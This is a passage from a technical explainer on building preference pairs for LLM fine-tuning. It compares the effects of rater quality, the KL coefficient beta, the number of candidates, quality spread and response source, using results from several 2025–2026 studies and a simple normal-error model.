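Another test in the same study varied only $\beta$, using the same verdict-only judge and 40,000 prompts throughout. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at $\beta = 0.1$ to 1122 at $\beta = 0.002$, although $\beta = 0.02$ did slightly better than $0.01$. That is a gain of 765 points, compared with the roughly 620 that the fitted formula gives for enlarging a verdict-only judge from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Changing $\beta$ therefore seems to have mattered about as much as changing the judge, although ratings from separate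 sets of comparisons aren't strictly comparable.

At $\beta = 0.1$, training barely changed the policy, so a better judge would have helped little. The recorded KL divergence was about 0.06, compared with 0.89 at $\beta = 0.002$, though smoothing makes these figures approximate. Lowering $\beta$ raised both the judge's rating and the gold rating, so these runs stopped before they reached over-optimization. The lowest value tested worked best, so the runs don't show how much further $\beta$ could fall before the judge's errors began to lower the gold rating.

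The low learning rate in Oh and colleagues' runs with GPT-5 raters may have limited those policies in the same way. A developer who sees no benefit from a better rater should first check that training is changing the policy at all.

### Pairs that need no rater

Rating quality does not always limit training. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) matched one of the strongest open recipes of the time without a rater. For each of the prompts used for Tülu 3, an open 8B model, they generated one answer with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and one with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and always used the 3B model's answer as the chosen response. They then trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT with DPO on these pairs.

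The original Tülu 3 data came from much stronger models, and GPT-4o scored the responses for about $10,000. The table shows the average over 11 benchmarks.

| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Average score |
|---|---|
| No DPO | 57.2 |
| Qwen 1.5B chosen over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3B chosen over 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 3B chosen over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs, scored by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The 3B model averaged 57.5 on the same benchmarks, about the same as the policy before training, so imitation alone couldn't have produced the policy's six-point gain. Most of the gain came from the contrast between the two responses in each pair. Contrast also had a large effect in a smaller experiment, where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started with an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4, but DPO on pairs in which the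 preferred answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1. DPO learned to add headings and continued far past three. This kind of extrapolation is useful when the preferred answer is better, rather than just having more headings.

Geng and colleagues explain the effect with a simplified classifier. Suppose $\theta^*$ is the direction of perfect answers, and each teacher model is partly aligned with it: $\theta_c = \alpha_c\theta^* + e_c$ for the teacher behind the chosen responses and $\theta_r = \alpha_r\theta^* + e_r$ for the teacher behind the rejected ones, where the $e$ terms are their errors. Training toward one and away from the other moves the student along

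$$\theta_c - \theta_r = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)\,\theta^* + (e_c - e_r)$$

The useful part is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, however weak both are. In a space with many dimensions, the leftover errors are usually unrelated to the student's own, so they do the student little harm at first. The argument fails if these errors line up with the student's existing faults or if training goes on too long.

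GPT-4o's labels matched the rule "the larger model's answer is better" on 80.5% of the pairs. Relabeling all the pairs with GPT-4o, a much stronger rater, therefore changed about a fifth of the labels, but the policy's average score changed little, from 63.4 to 62.9. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common falsehoods, rose from 57.7 to 62.4, while its mathematics score fell by 2 points.

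The quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more. Using all 21 combinations of seven Qwen models, the researchers found that scores rose with the average gap until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then leveled off. Improving the chosen responses also helped little once they were as good as the policy's own. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the chosen response's quality mattered most, but they measured AlpacaEval 2 win rates instead of a benchmark average. Pairs from two strong models could even leave the policy worse than it was before DPO. This happened when the 72B model's answers were chosen over the 14B or 32B model's, possibly because the policy learned to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

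Most of these pairs come from other models. The experiment closest to the procedure here used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own answers as the chosen responses and a 3B model's as the rejected ones. The average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, and reversing the labels lowered it to 63.2. The gain is small, but it required no rater and no response better than the policy's own.

### What the rater was filtering out

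A year later, Delta Learning worked much less well in a wider test. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) took an existing dataset of responses written by several models and ranked by an LLM judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs in which Qwen3-4B's response was always chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's always rejected. The original data raised the average score of each of the six policies they trained. The Qwen3 data improved three of them, each by less than the original data did, and made the other three worse. For a seventh policy, OLMo2-1B-SFT, the original data raised the score by 4.80 points, while data from five different pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 on average.

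Their explanation is that two fixed models differ in habits as well as quality, and the habits give the label away. If the model behind the chosen responses shows some stylistic feature at a rate $p_c$, and the other model shows it at a rate $p_r$, that feature alone identifies the chosen response with accuracy

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, the presence or absence of bullet points alone predicts the label 75% of the time. More data doesn't weaken this shortcut, since both models still use bullet points at the same rates.

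The data did contain these shortcuts. The larger model's answer was longer in 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the pairs from two Gemma models, compared with 55% in the original data. For a pair of OLMo models whose answers had no such length difference, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could distinguish chosen from rejected answers to mathematics problems quite well, and it did so perfectly for another pair. During training, the policies learned to order single-pair data far more accurately than the original data, but did not get better at the benchmarks.

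To test the explanation, Curci and colleagues drew responses from nine models and ranked them by the models' benchmark scores, again without a judge. Gemma-2-2B's average gain rose from 0.82 points with single pairs to 2.00. Two of the other three policies improved by smaller amounts, and Mistral-7B didn't improve. All the gains were still smaller than those from the original data.

This narrows the judge's role but doesn't settle it, because the original data had both more models and a judge. The missing comparison is a judge ranking responses from just two models. Geng and colleagues came closest when they had GPT-4o relabel their Qwen pairs, but this didn't improve results. The two teams also used different generators, policies and training settings. In the later study, single-pair data was sensitive to the learning rate, and rates that suited the original data often caused large losses.

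When one policy writes both responses, $p_c$ and $p_r$ are equal before rating, so no difference between generators can reveal the label. Neither response is expected to be better, either, so without a rater the labels would be random. Delta Learning can do without a rater because its choice of models already determines which response is labeled better. With a policy's own samples, any link between a habit and the label must come from the rater or from a real link between the habit and quality.

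Olmo 3's developers also saw no improvement from a better judge and stronger response-writing models until they made sure that some responses were weak, as the previous section described. Curci and colleagues note that the Olmo 3 team also used pairs from a large and a small model, and found that these and judge-ranked pairs complemented each other. Here too, models other than the policy wrote most of the responses. A policy's own samples usually vary less in quality, which makes them harder to rank.

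### Weak raters, confident labels

A rater smaller than the policy can still be useful if it is less confident about the pairs it is likely to mislabel. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained annotator models with 125 million and 500 million parameters on 30% of the human labels in Anthropic's dialogue data. On the combined data, the annotators agreed with people on only about 64% of the remaining pairs. The researchers then trained much larger policies on those pairs, using either all of an annotator's labels or only those with the widest score margins.

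The figures below show how often a separate reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the SFT model's, averaged over three versions of the data.

| Labels used for DPO | OPT-1.3B policy | Qwen2.5-7B policy |
|---|---|---|
| Human, all pairs | 65.7% | 60.4% |
| Weak annotator, all pairs | 66.7% | 60.8% |
| Weak annotator, most confident 30% | 70.0% | 66.9% |

Under the earlier normal-error model, a rater that labels 64% of all pairs correctly would be right about 76% of the time on the 30% of pairs with the widest margins. Keeping only those pairs would raise label accuracy by about 12 percentage points without changing the rater. For comparison, enlarging the annotator from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters raised its accuracy from 62.5% to 65.7%.

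Afzali and colleagues prefer to keep every pair and multiply its loss by a weight, $2\sigma(m) - 1$, where $m$ is the annotator's margin. A margin of 0.2 gives a weight of 0.10, and a margin of 3 gives 0.91. Weighting beat the 30% cutoff on both policies and raised the Qwen policy's average to 72.7%. It also removes the need to choose a threshold, which is useful because the best threshold varied between datasets.

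The claim that weak annotators beat people needs more caution. These were single runs on existing pairs, and a reward model scored the policies. An annotator trained on human labels may agree with another reward model more than individual people do, whether or not its labels are better. The policies also started from different SFT models, because each SFT model was trained on the responses that its own set of labels marked as chosen. If the scorer compared each policy with its own SFT model, a weaker starting point would have made the gain look larger. The comparison between training on all of the weak labels and training on only the confident ones is more convincing, since the same annotator made both sets.

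### When a better judge did help

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a direct test on a policy's own samples in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*. They trained a judge called RISE from Qwen2.5-32B on about 20,000 fine-tuning examples and 20,000 preference pairs. RISE scored 92.7 on the original RewardBench, against 86.7 for GPT-4o. They then sampled 16 responses per prompt from an internal policy, ran a knockout tournament with each judge, and used the two best and two worst responses to make DPO pairs.

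On AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark scored out of ten, the policy improved from 7.20 to 7.40 with GPT-4o as the judge and to 7.60 with RISE, so the more accurate judge doubled the gain. GPT-4o also graded the benchmark, which should have favored the policy trained on its judgments, so the higher score with RISE is more credible.

The size of RISE's lead on AlignBench is harder to trust. The benchmark has two parts, and RISE led by 0.11 points on reasoning and 0.02 on language. No average of those leads can produce the reported overall lead of 0.20, and each policy's published average is lower than both of its part scores. Yu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy, and outsiders can't repeat the test because the policy is internal.

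The benefit of a larger reward model can depend on the task. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues enlarged the reward model for PPO, a reinforcement learning method, from 13 to 70 billion parameters. Mathematics scores improved by up to 5%, but scores in other categories rose only marginally. A larger reward model can catch calculation errors that a smaller one misses. On open-ended requests, the smaller model may already detect most of the differences that the benchmarks measure.

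### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model's accuracy doesn't measure how far apart its scores are. Razin and colleagues' 2025 analysis of reward models as teachers proves that this matters for policy gradient methods. When a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, the training objective is almost flat, so learning is very slow even if the reward model orders every pair correctly. A less accurate model with more widely spread scores can train a better policy in the same time.

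The formula from the section on rater errors shows why. A policy gradient pushes a response up in proportion to $\pi(y)\,(r(y) - \bar r)$, its probability times its score above the average. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often. If one reward model scores the better response 1 point higher, the push on that response is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. If another scores it 0.01 points higher, the push is 0.0025. Both reward models are 100% accurate on this pair, but training with the second takes about a hundred times as many steps at the same learning rate.

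Multiplying all the scores by 100 would fix this example. It wouldn't help with a reward model that separates good answers from gibberish by a wide margin but hardly distinguishes the answers the policy actually gives. The spread of scores depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so training with the same reward model can be fast for one policy and slow for another.

Does this carry over to preference pairs? For ordinary DPO, mostly not. The loss uses only the order, so an accurate reward model with tightly packed scores would teach at full speed. But three choices covered earlier bring the problem back:

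- A minimum margin discards most of the pairs if the scores are close together.
- A judge with a coarse scale gives close responses the same mark, and ties yield no pairs.
- Losses that use the margin, such as reward distillation, set a small target for a small score difference.

Real raters are also more likely to misrank responses when their scores are close together, because a small error is enough to reverse the order. DPO gives these misranked pairs full weight, so poor separation is more likely to make the policy learn the wrong preferences than to slow its learning.

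### Four possible limits

These experiments differ in how much a better rater helped because different factors limited what training achieved in each. The four possible limits are how much the candidates differ in quality, how well the rater tells them apart, how well the pairs fit the policy, and how far training moves the policy.

The normal-error model puts numbers on the first two. Let $\sigma_q$ be the standard deviation of quality among the policy's responses, $\sigma_e$ that of the rater's errors, and $m_N$ the average of the best of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen response's expected quality, measured from the policy's average, is

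$$m_N\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

The table starts with five samples per prompt and $\sigma_q = \sigma_e = 1$, then changes one thing at a time.

| Setting | Rater's accuracy on random pairs | Chosen response's expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75% | 0.82 |
| Better rater | 85% | 1.04 |
| Perfect rater | 100% | 1.16 |
| 16 samples | 75% | 1.25 |
| Twice the spread in quality | 85% | 2.08 |

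Halving the rater's typical error increases its accuracy from 75% to 85% and raises the chosen response's expected quality by 0.22. Keeping the 75% rater but sampling 16 responses instead of 5 raises expected quality by 0.43, more than switching to a perfect rater would. Sampling about nine responses would match the gain from the 85% rater.

Doubling the spread helps most. It puts the best response further above the average, and it makes the same rater more accurate because its errors are smaller compared with the differences it has to detect. This fits Olmo 3, where using a better judge brought no improvement while nearly all the responses were good. However, the calculation assumes that average quality stays fixed. A higher temperature or weaker response-writing models can widen the spread by adding bad responses, which increases the contrast within a pair but doesn't improve the chosen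 response.

The comparison between more samples and a better rater does not hold in several cases. If the rater has a systematic bias or makes rare but very large errors, extra samples can do more harm than good (see the section on rater errors). Nearly identical samples add less than independent ones. An LLM judge must also rate each extra response, so 16 samples may cost more than 5 samples with a better judge.

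More samples don't always help DPO either. When *Finding the Sweet Spot* paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest, results stopped improving reliably at around 20 samples. For hard problems, quality isn't normally distributed. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, even 16 samples usually contain no correct answer for a better rater to find.

Raychev and colleagues' setup was unusually favorable to better judges. With two stories per prompt, the chosen one can't be far above average, and the judge decides every label. The model predicts an expected quality of 0.40 with a rater that is 75% accurate and 0.50 with one that is 85% accurate. It also wrongly predicts that the reasoning judges would win, because it assumes that errors have no pattern and that the rater stays as accurate as it was on the fixed test.

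How well the responses suit the policy can matter even when every label is right. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with up to 72 billion parameters on code and mathematics. GPT-4o or another strong model wrote the chosen responses, and tests or answer keys confirmed that these were correct and the rejected ones wrong. Only the model that wrote the rejected responses varied. A 14B policy's success rate on coding problems was 59.7% when the rejected programs came from the original 14B model and 63.3% when they came from a 1B Llama model.

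Rater quality can't explain those 3.6 points, because every label was correct in both cases. Cai and colleagues suggest that the policy's own failures were near misses that shared most of their content with correct answers, so making them less likely also suppressed useful features. In support, results were better when the starting policy assigned lower probability to the rejected programs, 63.1% against 61.9% with one source. When the small model supplied the failures, both responses in each pair came from outside the policy. The finding therefore applies to training a policy on a stronger model's answers, and it may not hold when the policy also writes the chosen response.

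### An experiment to find the limit

A developer can find out which factor matters by changing one at a time. Take 10,000 prompts, sample 16 responses to each from the policy, and keep all of them with their scores. The baseline uses five of the 16, the current rater and the usual training settings. Each other arm makes one change:

| Arm | Change from the baseline | If it clearly beats the baseline |
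|---|---|---|
| Rater | A much stronger rater labels the same five responses | Pay for a better rater |
| Candidates | The current rater chooses from all 16 responses | Sample more, or vary the samples more |
| Fit | Outside responses replace half of the pairs, with the total unchanged | Mix sources |
| Training | A fifth of the usual β on the baseline pairs | Tune the training settings before changing the data |

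Every arm should have the same number of pairs, because an arm with more data could do better for that reason alone. Three training runs per arm, 15 in all, show how much results vary by chance. Evaluating the policies requires a rater that supplied none of the labels, along with benchmarks and some human comparisons. The stronger rater would probably favor the policy trained on its own labels, which would make a better rater look worthwhile.

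For mathematics and code, an answer key or a set of tests can replace the stronger rater and set an upper limit on what any rater could achieve on correctness. Suppose the policy scores 52% before training, 60% after training with the current rater, and 62% after training with the answer key. The current rater then yields 8 of the 10 available points, and a better one could add no more than about 2 with the same candidates and settings.

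On open-ended tasks, a stronger rater may not exist or may cost too much for 10,000 prompts. The developer can instead test the effect of random labeling errors by reversing 10% and 20% of the current rater's labels at random and training on the results. If the policy hardly changes, removing a similar number of random mistakes is unlikely to help much. Systematic errors, such as favoring long answers, are more dangerous, and this test doesn't detect them.

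Some changes may also help only in combination. For example, better labels don't help if β is too high, and more samples don't help if the rater occasionally makes large errors. If no single change beats the baseline, the next run should combine the stronger rater with all 16 responses and the lower β. If that also fails, the limit is more likely to be the prompts or the policy itself.
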